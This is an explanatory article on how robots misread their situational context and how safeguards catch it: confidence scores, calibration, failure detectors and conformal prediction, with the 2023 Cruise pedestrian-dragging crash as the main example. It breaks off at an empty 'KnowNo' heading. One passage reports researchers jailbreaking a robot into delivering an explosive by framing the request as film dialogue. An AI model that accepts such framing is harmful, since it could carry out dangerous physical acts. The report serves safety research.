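# Confidence scores, second checks and human escalation as safeguards when robots misread their context

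## How a robot assigns a context and how it goes wrong

A mobile robot senses its surroundings with cameras and other sensors, estimates what is there, chooses an action and sends commands to its motors. Industrial robots mostly did this inside fenced cells or along fixed routes, where engineers could write the safety rules in advance, such as stopping if someone opens the gate or never exceeding a set force. Safety rules are harder to write for robots that share hospitals, homes and streets with people, because the right rule depends on what is happening. A speed that suits a hospital corridor at three in the morning endangers people there during visiting hours.

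A robot's *context* is the kind of situation it is in, insofar as that determines which rules or actions are appropriate. *Context assignment*, or attribution, is the step in which the robot assigns a context to the present scene. A *context misclassification* is a wrong assignment where the assigned context calls for different behavior than the actual one. This definition excludes harmless mistakes, such as taking a hallway with one sleeping visitor for an empty one when both call for the same speed and path.

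### From sensor data to movement

A wheeled robot carrying supplies down a hospital hallway receives distances and pixels from its sensors. Perception software turns these into objects with positions and speeds, such as seven people, two doors and a trolley. The robot must then infer a context from these objects, such as "crowded", "empty" or "evacuation", and designers can build this step in several ways. A hand-written condition might count the people within ten metres. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can describe the scene when the software prompts it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements and may never produce a label. Its context assignment is then implicit in its plan, and an observer can only infer it from how the robot moves.

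The robot then selects a rule based on the context. In an empty hallway, it may drive down the middle at walking pace. In a crowded one, it should slow down, keep to one side and give way. If people are evacuating, it should abandon the delivery and get out of the escape route, which may mean moving faster than it would in a crowd. A planner computes a path that follows the rule, and a controller converts the path into wheel speeds.

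A robot's judgement about its situation can determine a number, such as the distance it keeps from a person. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A rule that only prevents collisions might keep the robot 0.3 metres from the child, while a rule that allows for burns might require 1 metre. A robot that missed the significance of the pan would follow the collision rule correctly and still get too close to the child.

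Ordinary collision checks don't catch this kind of mistake. The literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) works through the standard check for a robot in a warehouse aisle. The distance the robot needs to stop is its speed times its reaction delay, plus its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, plus a margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres. If a hidden corner leaves only 0.8 metres of reliably clear floor, the robot should not proceed. In the hallway during a fire, the same robot can keep more than 0.95 metres of clear floor ahead of it at every moment and still be driving towards the people trying to leave.

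### What counts as a context error

A robot in that hallway can also fail in ways that look like a context error from outside. It may mislabel a wheelchair as a trolley. It may recognise the evacuation but plan badly, choosing a route that ends in front of the stairwell door. Or a brake may stick. In a pure context error, the software locates every person and door correctly and the motors work, but the robot mistakes the evacuation for a busy hallway and plans accordingly.

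Kim and colleagues make a related distinction between action safety, which concerns physical limits such as collisions and joint forces, and decision safety, which concerns whether an action suits the situation. In their example, a robot hands someone a knife, and a filter that checks only geometry and force cannot detect the danger. They add human-centred safety, meaning that people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. Context errors fall mostly under decision safety, though they can cause physical harm when the robot acts on them.

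In practice the categories overlap. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that learn, observes that failures rarely stay in the part of the system where they began, and that physical motion can amplify them before anything corrects them. A robot that mislabels smoke as steam, for example, can then assign the wrong context. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a better object detector won't help a robot that misreads the situation after identifying every object correctly.

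### Three causes

Some scenes are ambiguous. A fire drill and a fire can look the same from the middle of a hallway, and so can an evacuation and a change of shift. A traffic light carried on the back of a truck is a real traffic light, but it doesn't control any traffic. A better model may not help if it has only the same single image, since the deciding fact may lie outside the frame, in the building's alarm system or in what happened ten seconds earlier.

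Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tuned on and those it now operates in. For example, a robot that learned to recognize evacuations in a hospital that uses bells may move to one that uses flashing lights and recorded announcements. Kim and colleagues list made-up content, weak spatial understanding and poorly calibrated uncertainty among the faults that VLMs and VLAs show under shift. Poor calibration is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the robot's own confidence, because the confidence score becomes less reliable in the same conditions as the robot's reading of its context.

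The remaining cause is deception, as when someone plants a sign, plays a recorded alarm or describes a situation falsely. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (Penn Engineering, 2026) describes a case in which researchers got a chatbot to deliver an explosive device by framing the instructions as film dialogue. The requested act stayed the same, but the framing changed the apparent situation from a real attack to a piece of fiction.

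Engineers have traditionally treated random faults (safety) separately from deliberate attacks (security). Feng and colleagues argue that the two often converge in robots. For example, a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same false reading in a lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser light. The robot may have no way to distinguish them. The difference still matters a lot for estimating risk, because an attacker can search for an input that works and then repeat it, so an error rate measured on ordinary scenes gives little idea of the rate under attack.

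### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows the whole chain from sensor data to injury. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the federal road-safety agency, gives a shorter account. Both documents therefore come from the company or its contractor. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) is independent and more critical, but it draws on the same published material.

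At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody inside and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 miles per hour and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise software had detected her more than half a minute earlier and tracked her steadily until that first impact, but only intermittently afterwards. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and ran over her with its left front wheel.

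The failings up to this point were in tracking, prediction and braking. The context error came next, in Cruise's collision detection subsystem. After any collision, this subsystem assigned a context by classifying the type of collision, then selected a response. According to the recall report, the choice depended on the other road users involved, the place of impact and the apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay in place.

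The subsystem worked out the place of impact from the object's track just before contact. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidars. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the neighbouring lane, and the resulting track put her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. So the subsystem recorded a side impact, rated it as less severe than a frontal one, and commanded a pullover, where a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after contact. At 1.83 seconds it moved off again with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

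Exponent's analysis for Cruise identifies the car's finding of a side impact as the root cause of this second movement. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software no longer classified the object reliably, but this did not affect the response, because Cruise's collision rules treated everything that was not a vehicle as they would a pedestrian. The car carried out the pullover as designed, but it was responding to the wrong kind of crash because it had wrongly estimated where the pedestrian lay.

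The map also contained an error. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to put it, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot. With a correct map, the car might have stayed there despite the wrong context. This suggests that a context error can remain harmless as long as some unrelated piece of data happens to be right.

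The car stopped because the person's body resisted its motion, which made the wheel-speed readings diverge and triggered a stop routine meant for mechanical trouble. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never recognised the person, although her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. It detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them.

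Koopman disputes that the car was simply unlucky, because it had recent information that a pedestrian had probably been struck and had then vanished from tracking. He argues that this should have ruled out any further movement without at least an override from remote staff. Exponent comes close to conceding this, observing that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman also questions the pullover itself, which was designed to protect people after a different kind of crash and in this case injured someone. The industry calls the goal of a pullover a "minimal risk condition", but the term means only a stable stopped state, and reaching that state is not guaranteed to be the least risky action.

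Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software and wrote that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA, the US regulator, treated the recall as part of a wider inquiry into Cruise cars near pedestrians, which also covered two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise called the circumstances of the crash rare. That may be true, but a single crash can only illustrate how a context error unfolds and can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

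### Silent failure

The car's behaviour showed no sign of uncertainty between 1.83 seconds and the wheel slip. This is what Or calls *silent failure*, in which a robot or other autonomous machine seems sure of what it is doing although its picture of the world is wrong, has gaps or is physically impossible. No program crashes and no sensor reports an error.

He also gives a formal definition of silent failure, which applies when an approval step stands between the model's proposed action and the motors. A silent failure occurs when that step authorises an action that would not have been allowable had the true state of the world been known, that the evidence available at the time was too weak to justify, or both. The definition contains no confidence score, so the Cruise pullover qualifies whatever number the software attached to its side-impact finding. It is also stricter than the everyday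 sense because it includes lucky guesses. A robot that drives through a smoky hallway on poor evidence has failed silently even if it meets nobody.

In Or's warehouse example, a robot's plan passes several checks even though its map is out of date. The map makes the aisle look clear, and the planner proposes a shortcut. A filter on the instruction finds nothing malicious in "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. No component tests whether the map is current. Or's example concerns outdated geometry, not a context label, but a wrong label such as "empty hallway" would lead to the same sequence because every later step would rely on it without checking it.

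Or is the founder and chief executive of the company STATE16 and wrote the review under that affiliation. He mainly concludes that no existing line of research supplies a complete approval layer between model and motors. The definition is useful regardless of who proposes it, but the claim of a gap deserves more caution because he runs a business in the field.

### The case for layered safeguards

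If each later step accepts the label, a single safeguard at the end of the chain will often act too late or check the wrong thing. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue for layered, context-aware safeguards on roughly these grounds. They start from a contrast with chatbots, which can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous in nearly any conversation. Instructions to a robot are seldom dangerous in themselves. Pouring hot water into a mug is fine, for example, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The older method of shutting a robot down when it reached a preset limit worked because engineers could foresee most of the risks.

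They propose three lines of defence: explicit written rules for the AI model, safety checkpoints at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that covers when an action is safe. These are not equally useful when the model misclassifies the context. A written rule about evacuations has no effect if the model has labelled the hallway "busy", and training helps least in scenes unlike the training data. Checkpoints can still work after the model has chosen the wrong context, if they use information other than that context. Kim and colleagues similarly object to putting all the safeguards inside the model, because the model's own errors could then get past every one of them. The evidence Penn Engineering reports for the danger comes from attacks on AI-controlled robots, so it applies directly to deception. For ambiguity and distribution shift, the article relies more on reasoning.

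The safeguards would come in roughly this order. The robot first attaches a confidence score to its reading, which is its own numerical estimate of how likely the reading is to be right. The score is useful only if it has good *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Readings given 80%, for example, should be right 80% of the time. If the score falls below a cut-off, the same model or another one examines the scene again. A cross-check compares the context with a different signal. In the hallway, that signal could be the fire panel, and in the Cruise car it could have been the record of a struck pedestrian who had disappeared.

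Meanwhile, the robot restricts its movement or takes a fallback, a safe action such as stopping. Kim and colleagues suggest this particularly for slow models, with a fast layer applying cautious limits until the slower one has finished. Stopping does not suit every situation, though, because a robot that halts in a hallway during an evacuation becomes an obstacle. If the doubt persists, the robot escalates by handing the decision to a human operator. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one later reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood, but by then the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

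Any of these safeguards can fail in two ways. A *miss* is a wrong reading that the safeguard lets through, and a *false alarm* is a correct reading that it flags. Suppose a robot reads 1,000 scenes and gets 20 wrong. If a safeguard flags 15 of the 20 wrong readings and a tenth of the 980 correct ones, it produces 5 misses and 98 false alarms. It catches three-quarters of the errors, but about seven in eight of its warnings are needless, and each needless warning stops the robot, delays it or takes up an operator's attention. Researchers have seldom measured these rates for the context label itself. Most figures come from related problems, such as ambiguous instructions, unusual scenes and failed tasks, where a wrong answer does not always mean that the robot has applied the wrong rule.

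## How a robot scores its own reading of a scene

Designers can get a confidence score from a robot's software in four main ways. They can take it from the probabilities the model computes while answering, compare several answers to the same question, ask the model for a percentage, or train a small second program to predict mistakes from the model's internal activity. The methods differ in how much computation and access to the model they need. They also differ in what the score measures, which is often something other than whether the robot has read its context correctly.

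### Where the number comes from

A model that chooses from a list of labels gives each label a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, if a VLM in the hospital hallway is choosing between "crowded" and "empty" and gives them raw scores of 4 and 0, softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. "Crowded" gets 54.6 out of 55.6, or 98%. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them takes no extra computation, but the designer needs access to them, which many commercial models don't provide. The probabilities are also relative to the labels on the list, so if people are evacuating and the list has no label for that, "crowded" still gets 98%.

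Many VLAs choose from lists too. OpenVLA, an openly available model, describes each movement of a robot arm with seven *tokens*, six for motion and one for the gripper. The average probability of the chosen tokens can serve as a confidence score. However, this score measures confidence in the next movement, so it can be high for the movements involved in pulling over even when the robot shouldn't pull over. As Or writes, "model likelihood is not a safety certificate". Other VLAs, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, generate continuous movements instead of tokens, so they have no token probabilities to average.

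A confidence score based on agreement needs only the model's outputs. The designer runs several models, samples one model several times or rewords the prompt, then counts how often the answers match. If eight runs out of ten give "crowded", the score is 0.8. Repeated runs require more computation. According to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), generating ten candidate actions instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST, a version that uses tokens, about 2.2 times slower. Agreement is also weak evidence if every run makes the same mistake for the same reason.

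A designer can get a stated percentage from any model that answers in text, including one available only through a paid interface. The drawback is that the model takes time to write its answer. In a test by Park, Li and colleagues (*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, 2026), a fairly small VLM needed 2.3 seconds per step just to judge whether a robot arm was failing. The method is also mostly unusable with VLAs. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, observe that current ones lack the flexible text interface needed to answer questions about their own confidence.

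The remaining method uses *activations*, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it works. A small network learns which activations tend to accompany failure from past runs labelled as successes or failures. In Gu and colleagues' tests, this network added less than a millisecond per step. The designer needs access to the model's internals and a collection of labelled failures.

### Calibration and separation

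Researchers usually measure calibration with *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the readings into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the readings:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of readings in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a robot gives 60 readings a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 of them right, and gives 40 readings a confidence of 0.6 and gets 22 right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the upper bin, a gap of 0.1, and 0.55 in the lower bin, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The robot's confidence is therefore off by eight percentage points on average, and it is too high in both bins.

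A safeguard also needs right readings to score higher than wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right reading scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the 70 right and 30 wrong readings form 2,100 pairs. The right reading scores higher in 864 of them and ties in 972, so the AUROC is (864 + 486) / 2,100, or 0.64.

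A robot can do perfectly on either ECE or AUROC and poorly on the other. One that is right 70% of the time and gives every reading a score of 0.7 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which scenes need a second look. Another robot that is also right 70% of the time, but gives 0.95 to all of its right readings and 0.90 to all of its wrong ones, has an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of about 0.31. A cut-off at 0.92 would catch every mistake, even though a score of 0.90 would badly mislead anyone who took it as the probability that the reading was right.

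Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. With some labelled examples, a designer can fit a curve that converts the old scores into better calibrated ones. *Platt scaling* does this with an S-shaped curve. A curve that rises throughout doesn't change the ranking of the readings, so it can't improve the AUROC.

Because ECE is an average, it can also hide errors in rare contexts. Suppose a robot reads 1,000 hallway scenes, of which five are evacuations, and labels all five "crowded" with 95% confidence. Those mistakes add less than 0.005 to its ECE, so the robot could still look well calibrated overall.

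### Asking an agent for a percentage

Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, tested confidence stated as percentages in the video game Minecraft, a setup fairly close to scoring a context. They gave three AI agents 30 tasks, ten at each of three difficulty levels, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. Some tasks depended on the surroundings, such as finding a cow in a desert, and the agents might have to recognise the terrain, weather or time of day. Each agent gave one percentage for what it perceived, which the researchers checked against the game's data, and another for its plan, which they checked against whether the agent completed the task.

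Researchers compared five ways of asking an agent how confident it is. The plain version asks only for a confidence level. In the review version, one session produces an answer and a separate session judges it. In the step-by-step version, the agent reasons through what it perceives before giving a number, and in the plan-first version, it lays out an approach and then assesses it. In the ranked version, the agent lists several possible descriptions of the scene with a probability for each. GPT-4V is a general model from OpenAI, while MineLLM and STEVE are smaller models that their developers tuned for Minecraft.

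| Way of asking | GPT-4V: ECE / AUROC | MineLLM: ECE / AUROC | STEVE: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.58 |
| Review | 0.21 / 0.76 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.69 |
| Step by step | 0.16 / 0.83 | 0.34 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.72 |
| Plan first | 0.15 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.67 |
| Ranked | 0.17 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.68 |

Every alternative beat the plain question on both ECE and AUROC, for all three agents. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the wording, since MineLLM's best results on both measures were worse than GPT-4V's results with the plain question. The ranked version fits context assignment most naturally, because a robot could answer "70% shift change, 25% drill, 5% fire". With GPT-4V it was well calibrated, but its separation was noticeably weaker than that of step-by-step reasoning.

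Confidence in perception was more useful than confidence in reasoning when Yu and colleagues scored them separately. Perception had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.26 and 0.71 for reasoning. This is only partly reassuring for context errors, because a robot can perceive everything correctly and still infer the wrong context.

Yu and colleagues also prompted the agents to reinterpret the scene with a different focus, such as one object or the nearby obstacles, before giving a confidence score. Fifteen rounds lowered the ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 and raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84, with most of the gain in the first ten. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the variants they compared had different values before the first round.

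Reinterpretation helped the weaker agents less. Combining it with hypothetical questions, such as what would change if the object ahead were not an obstacle, lowered GPT-4V's ECE from 0.27 to 0.22 but left STEVE's almost unchanged (0.43 and 0.44). Adding a third technique, in which the agent generates several possible actions, lowered GPT-4V's ECE to 0.17, with an AUROC of 0.83. Step-by-step prompting alone had achieved about the same, so a designer short of time would probably try that first.

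These figures come from 30 tasks with five episodes each, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. GPT-4V is also several generations old. Some of the mistakes would not count as context misclassifications, because a wrong terrain label in Minecraft need not change what the agent should do.

### Confidence in models that output movements

Zollo and Zemel studied the token probabilities of four VLAs: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. They used LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They ran 500 trials in each of its four task suites, and for most of the study they took the confidence score before the arm moved. They counted a score as calibrated if it matched how often the robot completed the task, so the study doesn't measure whether a model had the right context.

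A higher success rate did not always come with better calibration in these tests. It did for OpenVLA, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060 on the suite about handling different objects, where it succeeded in 88.0% of trials, and 0.381 on the suite of longer tasks, where it succeeded in 53.2%. MolmoAct showed a similar pattern. But NORA had its worst ECE, 0.210, on the suite where it succeeded most often, at 96.0%. Since it failed only 4% of the time, overconfidence can explain at most 0.04 of that error, and the rest must come from scores that were too low. A safeguard built on NORA's scores would mainly produce false alarms, whereas overconfidence leads to missed failures.

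Zollo and Zemel suggest that the models' designs may explain the difference. OpenVLA's and MolmoAct's tokens stand directly for movements, while UniVLA and NORA use compressed codes, whose probabilities may be less closely related to success. As a control, Zollo and Zemel also replaced every confidence score with the average for that model and suite. This usually made little difference to the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Confidence before the first movement therefore seems to have been little help in predicting which trials would fail.

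Scores became more informative once the arm was moving. For OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed trials also tended to be widest around the middle. In one trial, where the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack, its confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before it touched the bottle and knocked it over. Zollo and Zemel had to wait until a trial ended to work out how far through it each score came, because a robot doesn't know in advance how long its task will take.

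A plausible explanation for the late decline is that after a robot has dropped something, the task may be lost, but the model can still assign a high probability to its next movement. A robot with the wrong context has a similar problem from the start. The Cruise car could have had high confidence in each steering command as it pulled over, but that confidence would not have indicated where the pedestrian was.

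Averaging all the scores so far in a trial improved the Brier score but generally worsened the expected calibration error (ECE). Failed trials received lower scores than successful ones, but the scores were still far too high. A fitted curve can correct this kind of miscalibration.

Two further techniques reduced the calibration error. One is a *prompt ensemble*, in which another language model rewrites the instruction 20 times, the VLA computes a confidence score for each version, and the final score is the average. The robot still acts on the original instruction. This lowered OpenVLA's ECE on three suites, from 0.088 to 0.053, from 0.060 to 0.036 and from 0.151 to 0.116, but barely changed the ECE of the other three models. With only about 42 trials per bin, the observed success rate typically differs from the true rate by four or five percentage points, so the smallest of these ECE values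 are hard to distinguish from zero.

Rewording also changed what OpenVLA would have done. On the spatial-relations suite, only 13.4% of the reworded instructions led to exactly the same first motion as the original, although the differences were mostly small. Averaging across rewordings reduces this sensitivity but doesn't change the camera image, so it would do little for a robot whose image shows a real traffic light but not the truck carrying it.

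The other technique, *action-wise Platt scaling*, fits a separate curve to each of the seven parts of a movement. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the parts, perhaps because a gripper opens or closes in nearly every training example while large wrist rotations are rare. Separate curves lowered the ECE by up to almost 20% compared with a single curve. A designer could in principle do the same for context labels, with one curve for "crowded" and another for "evacuation", but each curve needs labelled examples and evacuations are rare.

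### Detectors trained on activations

Gu and colleagues directly compared token probabilities with the alternatives. Their own detector, also called SAFE, takes the activations from a VLA's last layer and outputs a failure score at each step. One version scores each step separately and adds up the results, and another keeps a memory of earlier steps. They trained both on runs from some tasks and tested them on others. The table gives each type of score's best AUROC on new tasks, where AUROC is the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one.

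| Type of score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0 reproduction, different simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.54 | 0.69 | none | none |
| Agreement between actions | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Distance from past activations | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| SAFE | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Token probabilities did worst wherever they were available, and for OpenVLA they were close to chance. SAFE clearly led in two of the four settings. In the other two it was slightly behind methods that compare actions or measure how far the current activations are from those of earlier successes and failures. Picking the best result in each group favours these simpler methods a little, because Gu and colleagues tried more of them. On average across the four settings, SAFE's better version scored 0.78 on new tasks and the best single alternative scored 0.74.

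Park and colleagues identified a weakness in SAFE's training, which labels every step of a failed run as failing, even if the arm moved correctly until the last moment. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, is instead trained to score the most suspicious step of a failed run higher than the most suspicious step of a successful one, and to score the steps after the sharpest rise in score higher, on average, than the steps before it. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. On new tasks with OpenVLA, Hide-and-Seek reached 83.4% and SAFE 77.5%, while four scores based on token probabilities were between 49% and 53%.

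Collecting failures on a real robot is slow and can break things, so other researchers have tried to avoid it. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that doesn't need examples of failure, repeated sampling or an external VLM. It builds on the same idea of measuring how unusual the activations are.

These detectors all predict whether a robot will fail at its task, but a robot can complete its task while misreading its context. If the delivery robot drives through an evacuation and reaches the ward on time, that run would count as a success in the training data, and a detector trained on many such runs would learn to give them a low failure score. A dropped bowl counts as a failure even if the robot read the situation correctly. The method might carry over if someone labelled the runs by whether the robot read its context correctly, but these results don't show that a VLA's activations contain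 that information.

### Overconfidence in unfamiliar conditions

Zollo and Zemel cite earlier research in which neural networks were less well calibrated when their tasks differed from their training data. The hospital robot's task differs in this way when it moves from bells to flashing lights. Its softmax probabilities still add up to 1, with no share set aside for "unlike anything in training". Zollo and Zemel tested their own remedies almost entirely on familiar tasks, so their results leave it unclear whether those remedies would help here. A curve fitted in the old hospital may be wrong in the new one, and fitting another requires labelled scenes from the new hospital.

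Detectors trained on activations can also be less accurate on new tasks. On a real robot arm moving cubes, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 99.2% for SAFE on familiar tasks and 79.7% on new ones. Hide-and-Seek's accuracy fell less, from 96.6% to 91.4%. On kitchen tasks, though, SAFE did better on new tasks (87.8%) than on familiar ones (78.4%), so results from one set of tasks don't reliably predict results on another.

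*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) criticises both main kinds of detector because those that look for unusual activations memorise the training tasks, and those trained on labelled examples transfer poorly from one kind of disturbance to another. It proposes instead to estimate from the activations how far the task has progressed and to use that estimate as the warning signal. This approach is limited for context errors, since a robot can make steady progress on a delivery that it should have abandoned.

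Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct remedy in *SAFECAST*. They altered ordinary tasks slightly by adding distracting objects, changing the background or rewording the instruction. They then ran the robot again under these conditions and used the new runs to train a SAFE detector and set its alarm threshold. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantee about false alarms holds only if later runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

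The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the detector catches. On a real arm, in scenes with new objects, clutter and different lighting, the altered runs raised the F1 score from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST and from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0. A detector that sounded the alarm on every run would have scored 0.77 and 0.73 respectively, because more than half of the runs failed. Such a detector would be useless, since it would also stop every successful run, but the π0 detector scored lower still and so remained unreliable after the improvement.

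Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector in simulation, then adjusted it with a small number of altered runs on the real robot. It did better than a detector trained only on the real runs. This approach could reduce the need for real runs, which is encouraging for rare contexts such as evacuations, because a designer can simulate many of them but stage very few.

The designer still has to guess which changes the robot will meet. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may get worse under changes outside the set they prepared, and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. In the hospital with flashing lights, the method would help only if the designer had included flashing lights in that set.

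## Deciding when a score is too low to act on

A designer has to decide how low a confidence score can fall before the robot should stop relying on its own reading of the context. The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off. For example, a hospital robot might act on any reading that scores at least 0.8 and ask an operator about the rest.

A higher cut-off prevents more errors but means more questions for the operator. Suppose the robot reads 1,000 scenes and gets 100 of them wrong. With a cut-off of 0.6, it might ask about 50 of the wrong readings and 50 of the right ones, which leaves 50 errors uncaught. With a cut-off of 0.9, it might ask about 90 of the wrong readings and 400 of the right ones. That leaves only 10 errors uncaught, but the operator has to answer 490 questions instead of 100.

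Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured this trade-off with DUET, a model that follows written directions through simulated buildings. DUET requested help whenever the number of moves it couldn't rule out exceeded a limit, and the simulator supplied the right move. It completed 71.2% of routes without help, 76.9% when it requested help 6.4% of the time, 91.1% at 32.3% and 98.8% at 68.7%. Each extra percentage point of requests added almost 0.9 points of success up to 6.4%, but only about 0.2 above 32.3%. Success rates would probably be lower with a real operator, because the simulator's help was always correct.

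A fixed cut-off also doesn't correspond to a known error rate, because scores are often badly calibrated. The designer could try several cut-offs on labelled scenes and keep one with an acceptable error rate. Conformal prediction does this more carefully by accounting for the limited number of labelled scenes.

### How conformal prediction sets the cut-off

Conformal prediction gives a *prediction set* instead of a single best answer. This is the list of answers that the system can't rule out at an error rate, ε, which the designer chooses. For a robot reading its context, the procedure is:

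1. Collect N calibration examples, which are scenes of the kind the robot will meet, and label each with its correct context.
2. Run the model on each scene and compute a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the correct context. The score is near 0 if the model was confident and right, and near 1 if it was confident and wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score, q̂, is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/N quantile of the calibration scores, meaning that this fraction of them are no larger than q̂.
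4. In a new scene, keep every context to which the model gives a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.
5. Act if exactly one context remains, and ask if more than one remains or none does.

With 19 examples and an error rate of 0.1, the cutoff is the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18. If that score is 0.72, every context with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 stays in the set. For example, if an alarm sounds in the hallway, the model might give "drill" 0.55, "real emergency" 0.35 and "shift change" 0.10. "Drill" and "real emergency" both stay in the set, so the robot asks for help.

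The guarantee depends on where the new scene's own nonconformity score would rank among the other 19. The robot can't compute this score because it doesn't know the correct context, but the score exists. If the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions. In 18 of them, the score is no larger than q̂ and the set contains the correct context, so the set contains it at least 90% of the time. This argument relies on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new scenes wouldn't change their probabilities.

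This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor model makes the robot ask more questions. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) explains that the size of the prediction sets depends on how well the scores rank true answers above false ones.

The number of examples limits how strict the guarantee can be. With only eight examples and an error rate of 0.1, the formula gives position nine, which doesn't exist, so every context stays in the set and the robot always asks. A 10% error rate needs at least nine examples, and a 1% error rate needs at least 99. The 90% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 19 examples, about one calibration set in a hundred would give prediction sets that contain the correct context less than 70% of the time.

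The guarantee also allows some confident mistakes, because the correct context may be missing from the set in up to a tenth of scenes. Suppose there is a real fire, but the model gives "shift change" 0.93, "real emergency" 0.04 and "drill" 0.03. Only "shift change" reaches the 0.28 threshold, so the robot carries on with its delivery without asking. If such mistakes were common among the calibration examples, q̂ might rise to 0.97. The robot would then ask about any context with a confidence of at least 0.03, so it would ask in this scene, but also in a great many others. Conformal prediction compensates for overconfidence by making the robot ask more often, but when only one context reaches the threshold, it can't identify whether that context is wrong.

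The error rate can be higher than ε in the scenes where the robot acts alone. If ε is 10% and the robot asks for help in 60 of 100 scenes, all ten permitted errors could fall in the other 40, and a quarter of the decisions it makes alone would be wrong.

### KnowNo

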